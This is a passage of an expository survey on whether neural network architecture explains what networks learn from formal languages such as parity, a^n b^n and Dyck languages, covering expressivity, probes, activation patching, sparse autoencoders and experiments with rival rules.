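# Inductive bias and interpretability: whether architecture explains what neural networks learn from formal languages

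## Inductive bias, formal languages and the networks compared

An inductive bias is anything other than the training data that leads a learning system to one general rule when several fit the data equally well. In a neural network, part of this bias comes from the architecture, which is the form of the network's computation before training sets its parameters. This part is called the architectural prior. Interpretability research tries to describe, step by step, how a trained network computes its outputs. When researchers find a mechanism inside a network, it is an open question how far the architecture explains why training produced that mechanism and not another.

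Much of the evidence comes from small networks trained on formal languages, which are sets of strings with an exact rule for membership. Experimenters can generate as much data as they need and know the correct answer for every string, neither of which is possible with English. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) traces experiments of this kind back to 1989.

### Where inductive bias comes from

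Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, defines a bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances". Gordon and Desjardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, illustrate the idea with toy blocks. A learner sees a small blue cube that stands stably on a table and a small red sphere that rolls off. "Blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" both fit these observations, but the rules give different predictions for a small blue sphere. The first two blocks don't determine which rule to use, so the learner's prediction depends on its bias.

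Neural networks have several sources of bias. Training usually uses gradient descent, in which an optimiser starts from some initial weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) and changes them in small steps that lower an error score, the objective. Changing the initial weights, the rule for the steps or the objective can lead to a different solution on the same data. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) count all of these as sources of bias alongside the architecture. They also include the encoding of the data, such as whether a number is presented as a string of bits or as a picture. Earlier training is another source, because a network that has already learned one task starts the next with the weights from the first.

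Gordon and Desjardins also separate representational bias, which fixes the hypotheses a learner can state, from procedural bias, which fixes the order in which it searches them. An architecture contributes to both. It determines which functions the weights can produce, and it shapes the loss surface that gradient descent follows, so that some of those functions lie close to a typical starting point and others are very hard to reach. No learner beats another when averaged over all possible problems, so a bias helps only on the problems it suits.

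### What a network can express, what training finds, what it prefers

The claim that an architecture cannot learn a language might mean that no setting of the weights computes the language. It might also mean that such a setting exists but training does not reach it, or that training reaches a different solution that fits the same examples but fails on new ones. These three readings need different evidence, and the literature does not always distinguish them.

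Expressivity concerns whether suitable weights exist. *Theory of Neural Language Models* (Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, defines it as the set of functions that some version of the network implements, and learnability as the set that a training algorithm has a reasonable probability of reaching. Proofs about expressivity set an outer limit on what a network can learn, because training cannot find weights that do not exist. How informative that limit is depends on the idealisations in the proof. Theorists have shown that recurrent networks can compute anything a computer can, but those proofs assume unlimited steps and arbitrarily precise numbers, as *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) points out. Under more realistic assumptions, recurrent networks are far less powerful.

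An informal observation from the Dagstuhl seminar shows that a network can be able to express a task and still be slow to learn it. In the task "copy", each string is a word followed by the same word again. In "pairs", each symbol appears twice in a row, as in aabbcc. Small transformers learned either task quickly on its own. When the training data mixed the two, with a marker at the start of each string to identify its task, the networks still learned pairs fast but took roughly eight times as long to learn copy. A warm-up period on copy alone removed most of the delay. Lack of expressive power cannot explain the delay, since the same networks did eventually learn the mixture, and the seminar's working group could write down simple transformer solutions by hand. The group asked whether better training settings for each task would make the effect disappear.

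A network's preference among solutions matters only once training has succeeded. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, describes a trivial solution for any finite sample of labelled strings, which is a machine that stores every string with its label. This machine fits the sample perfectly but is useless on new strings. Finding the smallest machine that fits is computationally intractable in general, so there is no reason to assume that training finds the simplest solution.

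Suppose a network has learned from strings of up to ten binary digits whether the number of ones is odd. It might have stored a table. It might count the ones and check whether the total is odd, or it might keep a single bit and flip it at every one. All three agree on the training data. Longer strings expose the table, but no string of any length separates the counter from the flipping bit, because they compute the same function by different steps. A preference can therefore be a preference among functions or among mechanisms, and tests of accuracy reach only the functions. ("Preference" is meant statistically: training ends at one solution more often than at another.)

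Researchers disagree about how much the outer limits matter. The linguists Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz object to any contrast between hard and soft constraints on learning, arguing that every learner works with a fixed class of hypotheses, which is a hard constraint. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) answers that in large neural networks the limits of this class matter less than the soft constraints within it. If that is right, expressivity theorems are a poor guide to what large networks learn, and explanations must rely mostly on studying which hypotheses the networks prefer. But the reply is about large networks, and a network with a handful of internal numbers may well hit its hard limits on quite short strings.

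### The example languages

A string is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet, and a formal language is a set of such strings. The simplest one used here is parity, the set of binary strings with an odd number of ones. A finite automaton decides it with two states:

```
           +-0-+                +-0-+
           |   v                |   v
start --> (EVEN) -----1------> ((ODD))
             ^                    |
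             +---------1----------+
```

The automaton starts in EVEN and reads one symbol at a time. A zero leaves the state unchanged, a one switches it, and the double brackets mark ODD as the accepting state. On 1011 it passes through ODD, ODD, EVEN and ODD, so it accepts the string. Formally, a finite automaton consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states $Q$, a start state, a set of accepting states and a transition function $\delta$ that maps a state and a symbol to the next state. The regular languages are those that some finite automaton recognises.

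| Language | Rule | A member | Memory that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | odd number of ones | 10110 | two states |
| $a^n b^n$ | some number of a's, then equally many b's | aaabbb | one counter |
| Majority | more ones than zeros | 11010 | one counter |
| Dyck-1 | balanced brackets of one type | (()()) | one counter |
| Dyck-k, k ≥ 2 | balanced brackets of k types | ([]{}) | a stack |
| Dyck-k, depth at most m | the same, with limited nesting | ([]) for m = 2 | finitely many states |
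| Permutations of five objects | the shuffles in the sequence cancel out | a swap, then the same swap | 120 states |

No finite automaton recognizes $a^n b^n$, because it would have to remember the number of a's, which has no limit. A machine with a counter can recognize it by adding one for each a, subtracting one for each b, and accepting at zero, with a few ordinary states to check that no a follows a b. Majority also requires a count, in this case the number of ones minus the number of zeros. The order of the digits doesn't matter for either majority or parity, but flipping one digit always changes the parity, while it changes the majority only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. This difference bears on why parity is difficult for attention.

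The Dyck languages contain the strings of correctly nested brackets. With one type of bracket, a machine can recognize these strings by counting the open brackets. With two types (Dyck-2), it must also track the order in which they opened, since ([)] has matching numbers of each type but is incorrectly nested. Merrill describes the difference in terms of memory. The number of distinct configurations of a counter machine grows only polynomially with the length of the string, whereas Dyck-2 requires exponentially many. A stack, where the machine adds and removes symbols only at the top, provides them. If nesting depth is at most m, however, k types of bracket allow only $1 + k + \dots + k^m$ possible stacks (fifteen for two types and depth three), so a finite automaton can give each its own state. Experimenters often use Dyck languages because they capture nesting in general. By a theorem of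 Chomsky and Schützenberger, one can obtain every context-free language from some Dyck language by intersecting it with a regular language and then rewriting the symbols.

Composing permutations represents state tracking, which means working out a system's current state from the updates applied to it. Each symbol is a way to rearrange five objects, and the task is to compute the arrangement that results from the whole sequence. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, treat parity as the smallest case of the same problem, a system with two states in which the symbol 1 switches between them. Permutations of five objects are harder in one respect, because the order of the updates matters. Order also matters when tracking chess positions or the values of variables in a running program.

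The Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed in 1956, ranks languages by the memory their automata need. Regular languages need only states. Context-free languages, which include the Dyck languages, also need a stack. Context-sensitive languages, such as the set of all words repeated twice, need a tape of bounded length. The highest class needs a Turing machine, whose tape is infinite. Each class contains the ones below it. Counter machines do not fit this order, because two counters are enough for $a^n b^n c^n$, which no stack machine accepts, but no number of counters is enough for Dyck-2, which a stack machine does accept.

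### Four ways to process a sequence

In every architecture compared here, a vector $x_t$ represents the symbol at position $t$. The simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, keeps a second vector, the hidden state $h_t$, and updates it once per symbol:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

Training sets the matrices $W_x$ and $W_h$ and the vector $b$, and the function tanh maps every component to a value between −1 and 1. At symbol $t$ the network has access only to $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$, so $h_{t-1}$ must already contain anything the network will need later about the earlier symbols. Weiss (2022), in *Neural Sequence Models*, stresses that the network resembles a finite automaton with vectors in place of discrete states, and extracts automata from trained networks on that basis.

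The LSTM (long short-term memory, 1997) adds a memory cell $c_t$ and gates that control it:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means componentwise multiplication. The network uses $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ to compute the candidate content $\tilde{c}_t$ and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$, whose values lie between 0 and 1. When $f_t$ is near 1 and $i_t$ is near 0, the cell keeps its old value. When $f_t$ is near 0 and $i_t$ is near 1, the candidate replaces the old value, and when both gates are near 1, the candidate is added to it. A third gate controls how much of the cell is passed on as $h_t$. Like the simple network, the LSTM has access to the current symbol and its own previous state, but Weiss notes that $c_t$ is not confined to a fixed range.

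State-space models, also called linear recurrent networks, drop the squeezing function from the update:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B x_t$$

In S4, the matrix $A_t$ is the same at every step. In Mamba, it depends on the input but is diagonal, so each component of the state evolves separately. Other designs allow a full matrix that varies with the symbol. Each update again uses only $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. Because the updates are linear, two successive ones combine into one of the same form. Applying $(A_1, b_1)$ and then $(A_2, b_2)$ is equivalent to applying $(A_2 A_1,\; A_2 b_1 + b_2)$, where $b_i$ is the input term. A computer can therefore merge neighbouring segments in parallel and process $n$ symbols in about $\log n$ rounds, which is called an associative scan. The simple recurrent network and the LSTM have to process the symbols one after another.

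Transformers have no state that passes from one symbol to the next. Each layer turns the vector at every position into a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ by multiplying it with three learned matrices. Causal softmax attention then computes, at position $t$, a weighted average of the values so far:

$$a_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

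Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. "Causal" refers to the restriction $j \le t$, and "softmax" to the formula that turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A layer usually computes several such averages, called heads, in parallel. It adds their result to the vector already at position $t$, then adds the output of a small feed-forward network that works on that position alone. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The attention formula does not use a symbol's position, so designers usually supply a code for that position.

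At symbol $t$, a transformer layer can use the previous layer's vectors at positions 1 to $t$, but not what the same layer computed at position $t-1$. A chain of steps in which each depends on the last can therefore be no longer than the number of layers, however long the string, while a recurrent network makes one dependent update per symbol. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn to compute the state afresh from the whole history at every position, whereas a recurrent network has to learn to update its state as each symbol arrives.

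Barcelo and colleagues show that attention without the softmax becomes a linear recurrent network, whose state is the running sum of the products $k_j v_j^\top$ and has a fixed size. With the softmax, the network has to keep the keys and values of every earlier symbol, so its memory grows with the length of the string.

### Probes and activation patching

We cannot identify a network's mechanism from its accuracy alone. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that every recurrent network of noisy binary units has a feed-forward counterpart with the same relation between input and output after any chosen number of steps. Telling such networks apart requires examining their activations, the numbers that a network computes on its way to an output.

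A probe is a small classifier that predicts some quantity from a network's activations. For parity, a researcher would record the hidden state after each symbol and train the probe to tell whether the count of ones so far is odd. High accuracy on fresh strings shows that the information is present in a form the probe can read, but not that the network uses it, since activations can carry a value that has no effect on the output. A powerful probe could also learn to compute parity itself from a stored copy of the input, which is why most researchers prefer linear probes. Low accuracy does not show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form too complicated for the probe to read.

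Activation patching tests whether particular hidden units causally affect a network's output. He and colleagues used it on 30 gated recurrent networks, close relatives of the LSTM, trained to report the running parity of a binary sequence. The network reads one prefix and, separately, a second "donor" prefix. The experimenter overwrites a chosen set of hidden units with their values from the donor run, then lets the network continue on a shared suffix. If the output now follows the donor's parity, those units carried the parity information. All 30 networks were perfectly accurate, but the smallest set of units that passed this test in more than 90 per cent of swaps contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

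A successful patch shows that the chosen activations are enough to change the answer in the intended way. It does not show how the network arrived at their values, and the size of the smallest sufficient set depends on the threshold. A swap can also create a combination of activations that no real input produces, and the network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. Barcelo and colleagues raise a further limitation for language models, which is that researchers typically test a proposed circuit (a set of components thought to carry out a task) on prompts very similar to the one they derived it from.

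## The case that interpretability has neglected inductive bias

More than one function can fit the same training data, and more than one mechanism can compute the same function, so something other than the data must determine which function and mechanism a network learns. A description of one trained network does not identify that factor, so it gives little reason to expect the same mechanism in another network. No single text seems to make this whole argument. Its steps come from separate papers, most of which were written to argue for something else.

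### From data to function, and from function to mechanism

It is easy to see that a small sample leaves the function open. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a stronger claim. They consider a language model that fits its data source perfectly, on test strings as well as training strings, and show that this still does not fix its behaviour. The reason lies in the standard measure of fit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

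$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the source produces the string $x$, and $q(x)$ is the probability the network assigns to it. Strings that the source never produces have $p(x) = 0$ and add nothing to the sum. If the source produces only strings of the form $a^n b^n$, none of them begins with abaa, so the divergence does not constrain how the network continues that prompt.

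The language $a^n b^n$ combines two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, but a network could still satisfy the first by adding bb. Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on this language and gave it prompts of eight symbols that no ending could make grammatical. It made the numbers match in 43.7 per cent of cases, averaged over 20 random seeds, while an untrained network never did. They then trained two more networks, adding an objective that encouraged this behaviour in one and discouraged it in the other. All three trained networks reached the same minimal test loss, but their rates of matching differed widely.

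The 43.7 per cent must come from inductive bias, since the ordinary objective neither rewards nor penalises it. But the experiment does not show which bias is responsible. Neptune's *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2025), a commentary on the paper, reports that most of the architectures tested on such prompts still made the numbers match. These included LSTMs and Mamba as well as transformers, so the tendency is probably not specific to attention.

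Almost any string has some chance of turning up in real text, so Reizinger and colleagues also prove an approximate version that does not rely on impossible prompts. It concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For one family of data sources, and for any small divergence $\varepsilon$, they construct a model within $\varepsilon$ of the source that lacks this ability on long prompts. Such prompts are so rare that failing on them barely raises the average loss.

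Even a completely fixed function leaves the mechanism open, as the flipping bit $s_t$ and the counter $c_t$ for parity illustrate:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} \oplus x_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad c_t = c_{t-1} + x_t, \quad \text{answer} = c_n \bmod 2$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for addition modulo 2, and both mechanisms start from 0. On 1011 they go through these values:

| Symbol read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
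| Flipping bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running count | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

One network might compute parity by counting the 1s in a string, and another by flipping a bit at each 1. Given a string with three 1s, both output 1, for odd. A probe for parity could succeed on either network, so a researcher who wanted to tell them apart would have to look for the count itself, which distinguishes three 1s from one 1 when the flipping bit does not. A counter can add up the whole string at once and reduce the total afterwards, whereas the flipping bit has to be updated symbol by symbol. Attention may therefore favour counting and recurrence may favour flipping, but this needs to be checked inside trained networks.

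The choice of mechanism can matter even though the answers agree. Suppose someone retrains both networks to report whether the number of ones is divisible by three. The counter needs a new final step, but the flipping bit has discarded the information the new task requires. Reizinger and colleagues make the general point that models computing the same function with different weights can respond differently to fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task. A real counter also has limited numerical precision, so it may fail on very long strings where a flipping bit would not.

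### Description without explanation

These points count against interpretability only if its researchers don't routinely ask why training leads to one solution and not another. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra (2023) criticizes many of them for looking only at the finished network. She compares their accounts to the stories people told before Darwin, which gave each animal trait a plausible purpose. A component that looks meaningful may be left over from an earlier stage of training, or may be a side effect with no function.

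In one of her examples, language models represent two words more similarly when the words are close together in the sentence's syntax tree. This could be because the model builds sentences up hierarchically, or simply because syntactic neighbours such as "football match" tend to occur together. Saphra finds the hierarchical explanation more credible because, during training, both LSTMs and transformers encode local relations first and learn longer ones more easily when they can build them from familiar short phrases. She repeated her view to Quanta Magazine (2025), saying that "nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", an adaptation of a geneticist's remark about evolution.

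Saphra's remedy is to repeat each analysis on copies of the network saved during training. This shows when a mechanism forms, but it can't by itself separate the effect of the architecture from the effects of the initial weights or the objective. Saphra accepts that causal claims require interventions. For inductive bias, the natural intervention is to retrain the network with one factor changed, such as the architecture.

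*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) states the argument's conclusion most directly, calling most work on mechanisms "fundamentally descriptive". When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, they typically do not know whether the larger GPT-2 Medium has it too, or whether it would still form if the model were trained with a different random seed. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say more mildly that the field has generally prioritized describing mechanisms, and they list work on how mechanisms form as an exception worth extending.

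### An architectural explanation of linear features

Linear probes work well on transformers, which is surprising because transformers are deep and highly nonlinear. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) traces this success to the architecture. A transformer's last step, the unembedding, multiplies the final vector by a matrix to score each possible next symbol. Attention also passes information between positions through fixed matrices.

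If a linear readout can recover a feature of the context $c$, such as whether the text concerns France, from the activation vector $h(c)$, then for some vector $w$, the product $w \cdot h(c)$ depends only on the feature's value. When two contexts share that value, their activation vectors can differ in every direction perpendicular to $w$ but must have the same component along $w$. According to the theorem, the feature therefore occupies the same subspace in every context that expresses it.

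This is less than the paper's title suggests, because the definition of a feature already requires that a linear readout can recover it. The paper's more useful experiment addresses the harder question of why networks make their features linearly recoverable. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, but replaced the unembedding with a small nonlinear network. In one run the model reached about 95 per cent accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 per cent. Transformers that learn modular arithmetic usually arrange the numbers in a circle, but in this run the numbers were scattered. With other random seeds the circle did appear, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

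So a nonlinear output layer allows solutions that a linear probe cannot decode, and the random seed affects whether training finds one. This counts against the view that gradient descent and the training objective produce linear structure whatever the architecture, but the evidence comes from one arithmetic task. The paper's larger tests cannot distinguish that view from an explanation based on architecture, because all the language models in them have linear output layers. In one of these models, LLaMA3-8B, the vector for a class word such as "France" was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 86 to 98 per cent of attention heads, depending on the dataset. Either explanation would predict this result. Saurez and colleagues also warn that features which control what a model attends to may not be linear in this sense.

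### The priors built into interpretability tools

Interpretability tools have inductive biases of their own. A popular one, the sparse autoencoder, rebuilds each activation vector $x_t$ from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions $D$. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to a concept. If $z_t$ lists how strongly each entry contributes, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \|x_t - D z_t\|^2 + \lambda R(z_t) \right)$$

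where $R$ penalises the use of many entries. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the penalty in the role of a prior. Because the penalty is a sum of separate terms for each position, the prior is a product:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) = \prod_{t} P(z_t)$$

That amounts to assuming that the concepts at one word are independent of those at earlier words, and that the number of active concepts stays about the same throughout a text.

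Neither assumption fits language well. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe a model's activations rises steadily with position in the text. They also found that the preceding 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current activation. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that attention can predict from earlier activations and a sparse remainder, and requires only the remainder to be independent over time.

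Both kinds of tool were trained on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B and reconstructed them about equally accurately. On web text, the new method and the best sparse autoencoder each had a normalised error of 0.139. However, their descriptions of the activations differed. In "The old man the boat", the word "man" is the verb, although readers first take it for a noun. Clustering the sparse autoencoder's codes grouped the words to fit the misleading reading, while the predictable part of the new method linked them according to the correct one.

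Good reconstruction therefore does not determine the description, much as good test loss does not determine the network. The new method also has a prior. It assumes that the remainder is independent over time, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge need not be true. Some of their tests also favour the method by design, because a component built from earlier context will tend to change smoothly over a story whether or not the model separates its information that way. The evidence that standard sparse autoencoders miss slowly changing structure is stronger than the evidence that the new split matches the model's own computation. If one tool finds similar features in two networks, part of the similarity may come from the tool.

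### The case for reverse engineering without a theory of bias

Many interpretability researchers want to know what one particular network does, and for that purpose it may not matter how the network came to do it. If a small network seems to compute parity with a flipping bit, a researcher can read the update from its weights, swap the bit and see whether the answer changes. The finding holds even if nobody can explain why training produced that mechanism. Knowing the architecture's bias can't replace this test, because a network can end up with an unlikely solution. Saphra concedes part of this, accepting that researchers can establish that a neuron responds to some property without watching it develop, just as people knew that eyes see long before they had a theory of evolution.

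Researchers also have to find and describe a mechanism before they can explain how it forms. Simon and colleagues credit interpretability with giving theorists several phenomena to explain. One is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and predicts the symbol that followed it.

Interpretability researchers have no ready theory of inductive bias to borrow. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), researchers lack the descriptors to compare architectures precisely except by testing them. For example, they can't say in general what distinguishes a network with GELU units from one with ReLU units, two common choices of nonlinearity. The usual summary is that neural networks have a "simplicity bias", which *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) calls broad and vague. Interpretability researchers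 could reasonably proceed without waiting for a better theory.

Recurring mechanisms are a more serious problem for the argument. If networks with different seeds and architectures keep learning the same mechanism, then a description of one network is informative about others. Simon and colleagues collect evidence of such convergence. Image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language models and vision models become more alike as the models grow and improve. This structure may come from the data, in which case an account of the data might explain most of what the argument attributes to bias.

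But Simon and colleagues also caution that nobody knows how widely this convergence holds, and that it depends heavily on the measure of similarity. Networks with similar representations may still compute in different steps, and experiments on small networks have found different mechanisms behind equal performance. Even with convergence, inductive bias would still matter, because networks that all generalise instead of storing their training examples in a table must share some bias against the table. Convergence would, however, undermine the importance of *differences* between architectures. How much those differences matter is an empirical question, and the answer for large models trained on natural data may not be the same as for small ones trained on parity.

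### Work that already studies inductive bias

The word "neglected" is too strong for the field as a whole. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on mechanisms, has a full chapter on learning dynamics. Kendiukhov (2025) reviews developmental interpretability, the subfield that follows language models through training, though he calls it nascent. Barez and colleagues also note that in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert were already studying which functions particular neural architectures could represent.

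Some recent experiments manipulate the bias directly. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) uses one-layer transformers that learn addition modulo a fixed number to study grokking, a delayed jump from memorising the training examples to solving new ones. Moving layer normalisation, a step that rescales the network's vectors, strongly changed how soon the jump came. In state tracking, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that as the number of states and the sequence length increase, the training data transformers need grows much faster than the data recurrent networks need.

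The most direct attempt to measure bias is the inductive bias probe of Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. It tests how a pretrained network generalises from a small new dataset and, despite its name, does not read the network's activations. The bias it measures therefore includes the effects of pretraining. The experimenters choose a set of states that might underlie the sequences, such as positions on a board. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a few sequences labelled this way, and record its predictions for others. They repeat this with many random labellings.

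If the network generalises according to the proposed states, it should make the same prediction for sequences that end in the same state, and often different predictions for sequences that end in different states. Vafa and colleagues score both properties, because a network that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on the first. They argue that an ordinary probe cannot replace this test, because several different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and the probe doesn't show which of them the network uses on new tasks.

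They applied the test to five architectures after training each to predict the next symbol. In the "lattice" task, a marker moves left or right along a line of five positions or stays where it is, and it cannot move past either end. The legal sequences form a regular language. The other task was the board game Othello. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the predictions carry no information about the state:

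| Architecture | Lattice, same state | Lattice, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the lattice, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but their scores differed considerably, with the LSTM doing best and the transformer worst. Part of the LSTM's lead on the same-state score didn't come from pretraining, since without any it scored 0.46 against the transformer's 0.27. The order was different on Othello, where the LSTM had the lowest scores on both measures and the transformer had the highest on one. Evidently, an architecture's bias can't be ranked as good or bad for "state" in general.

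Vafa and colleagues then asked what the networks were using instead of the full state. They found that the networks were more likely to make the same prediction for sequences in different states if those states allowed the same next moves. On the lattice, for example, the three middle positions all allow every move. Next-symbol training rewards a network for knowing which moves are legal, so the objective seems to have helped create this bias.

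In a separate test, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicted simulated planetary orbits almost perfectly. They fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search produced a different, physically meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model that received the true masses, distances and velocities recovered Newton's law.

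These experiments show which functions a network tends to learn, or how quickly it learns them, but not how it computes them. The LSTM, for example, could have tracked the marker in more than one way and still scored highly on the lattice. It is fairer to say that interpretability has neglected studies that change one source of bias, hold the data fixed and then look inside the network, as Saurez and colleagues did when they replaced the output layer.

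## How experiments on formal languages separate bias from data

To find out how architecture affects learning, an experimenter picks a formal language, samples strings from it and trains several architectures on the same strings. Each architecture gets many runs from different initial weights, so that one lucky start does not decide the result. The experimenter then tests the networks on inputs for which rival rules give different answers. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, state the condition formally. Two rules $C_1$ and $C_2$ are rivals if

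$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \text{ for every training input}, \qquad C_1(x) \neq C_2(x) \text{ for some test input}$$

Both rules fit the training data equally well, so if the networks consistently follow one of them on the test inputs, their inductive bias must be the reason. If two architectures trained in the same way follow different rules, the difference probably comes from the architecture.

### Telling rival rules apart

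Suppose the training set contains the five strings $a^n b^n$ with $n$ from 1 to 5, that is, ab, aabb and so on up to aaaaabbbbb. A network could fit them with the rule "equal numbers of a's and b's", with the rule "a's first, then b's", with both rules together, or with a memorised list. These are the answers each would give on four test strings:

| Test string | Equal counts | a's, then b's | Both rules | Memorised list |
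|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaabbb | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| aaaaaabbbbbb | yes | yes | yes | no |
| aabbb | no | yes | no | no |
| abba | yes | no | no | no |

The string aaabbb doesn't help tell the four candidates apart, because it was in the training set. The other three strings are enough, because the pattern of answers to them differs for each candidate.

But this works only for the candidates in the table. "Begins with a and ends with b" also fits the training set, and it agrees with "a's, then b's" on all four test strings. Separating those two requires another string, such as aabab. A "no" on aaaaaabbbbbb is also ambiguous, because a network that counts correctly only up to five would give the same answer as one that has stored a list.

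The five strings also fit a rule that accepts everything. Next-symbol training penalises this rule, because any probability the network gives to other strings reduces what is left for the five in the data. A network that learns to classify strings needs negative examples instead. If the training set labels abba and aabbb as non-members, only the full rule and the list still fit, out of the rules in the table. The experiment can reveal less about bias when the data exclude more of the competing rules.

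### Ambiguous training sets

Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained networks that read one string and produce another on a single example, which mapped a string of $l$ a's to a string of $l$ b's. A network that has learned to count should produce seven b's when given seven a's, whereas one that has memorised the output should produce $l$ b's whatever the input. They trained 100 networks of each type. More than 97 per cent of the transformers memorised the output, as did more than 90 per cent of the convolutional networks, which combine each symbol with its close neighbours.

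LSTMs behaved differently, and their behaviour depended on the length of the example. No LSTM without attention counted perfectly when the example had 10 symbols, but 7 per cent did at 20 symbols, 97 per cent at 30 and 100 per cent at 40. In a similar task, the single example mapped $l$ a's to $2l$ b's, which fits both "double the number" and "add $l$". At $l = 10$, 95 per cent of these LSTMs added, and at $l = 20$, 94 per cent doubled. Any claim that LSTMs are biased towards addition or multiplication therefore needs to specify the data.

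The share of networks that follow a rule perfectly is a crude measure, because a network may lean towards a rule without following it everywhere. Kharitonov and Chaabouni also used description length. After training on the original example, they revealed the answers that a candidate rule gives to the test inputs, one at a time, and retrained the network after each. The score adds up how surprising each answer was beforehand:

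$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_{t-1}(y_t \mid x_t)$$

Here $p_{t-1}$ is the probability from the network trained on everything revealed before step $t$. A low total means the network learns the rule easily. For LSTMs without attention and an example of length 10, the total was 88 units for counting and 49 for memorising. So these networks were biased towards memorising, although none of them followed either rule perfectly.

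This design can mislead if it omits a rule that also fits the training data, as happened in one of Kharitonov and Chaabouni's tasks. They trained networks on four strings of nine symbols, such as aaaabaaaa, with the middle (fifth) symbol as the answer. On test strings with the same symmetrical form but other lengths, 69 per cent of transformers gave the middle symbol every time, and none consistently gave the fifth. Kharitonov and Chaabouni concluded that transformers have a bias towards hierarchical rules, since the middle symbol is the most deeply nested. Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, pointed out that the middle symbol in these strings is also the rarest. They added test strings such as abaaa, where the middle symbol is a and the rarest is b. On this wider test, 79 per cent of the transformers always chose the rarest symbol and none always chose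 the middle one.

Wilson and Frank then trained new networks on 40 strings of varying length. When all lengths were equally common, every architecture tended to favour the rarest symbol. When short strings were more common, as they are if a grammar decides at random whether to nest once more, the transformers still favoured the rarest symbol. The LSTMs and convolutional networks tended to favour the middle symbol instead, though not consistently. Both training sets fit both rules, but the frequencies of the lengths changed which rule the LSTMs and convolutional networks favoured.

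Wilson and Frank also found a fault in a task on combining meanings, in which networks learn that a modifier meaning "thrice" triples the output for the symbol after it. Kharitonov and Chaabouni had tested each network on whichever of 40 symbols it had not seen with the modifier in training. A network trained on 36 combinations had to get only four right to count as perfect, while one trained on six had to get 34 right. With a test set of constant size, Wilson and Frank found much less consistent generalisation.

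### Languages that differ in one feature

Another way to expose a bias is to keep the architecture's task the same and change one feature of the language. English and Japanese differ in many ways besides word order, so a gap in performance between them is weak evidence about the effect of word order. White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, avoided this problem by writing one small artificial grammar with six switches, which yield 64 languages. For example, one switch puts the subject before or after the verb phrase, and another puts the adjective before or after the noun. Every sentence has a counterpart in each of the other languages, with the same words in a different order.

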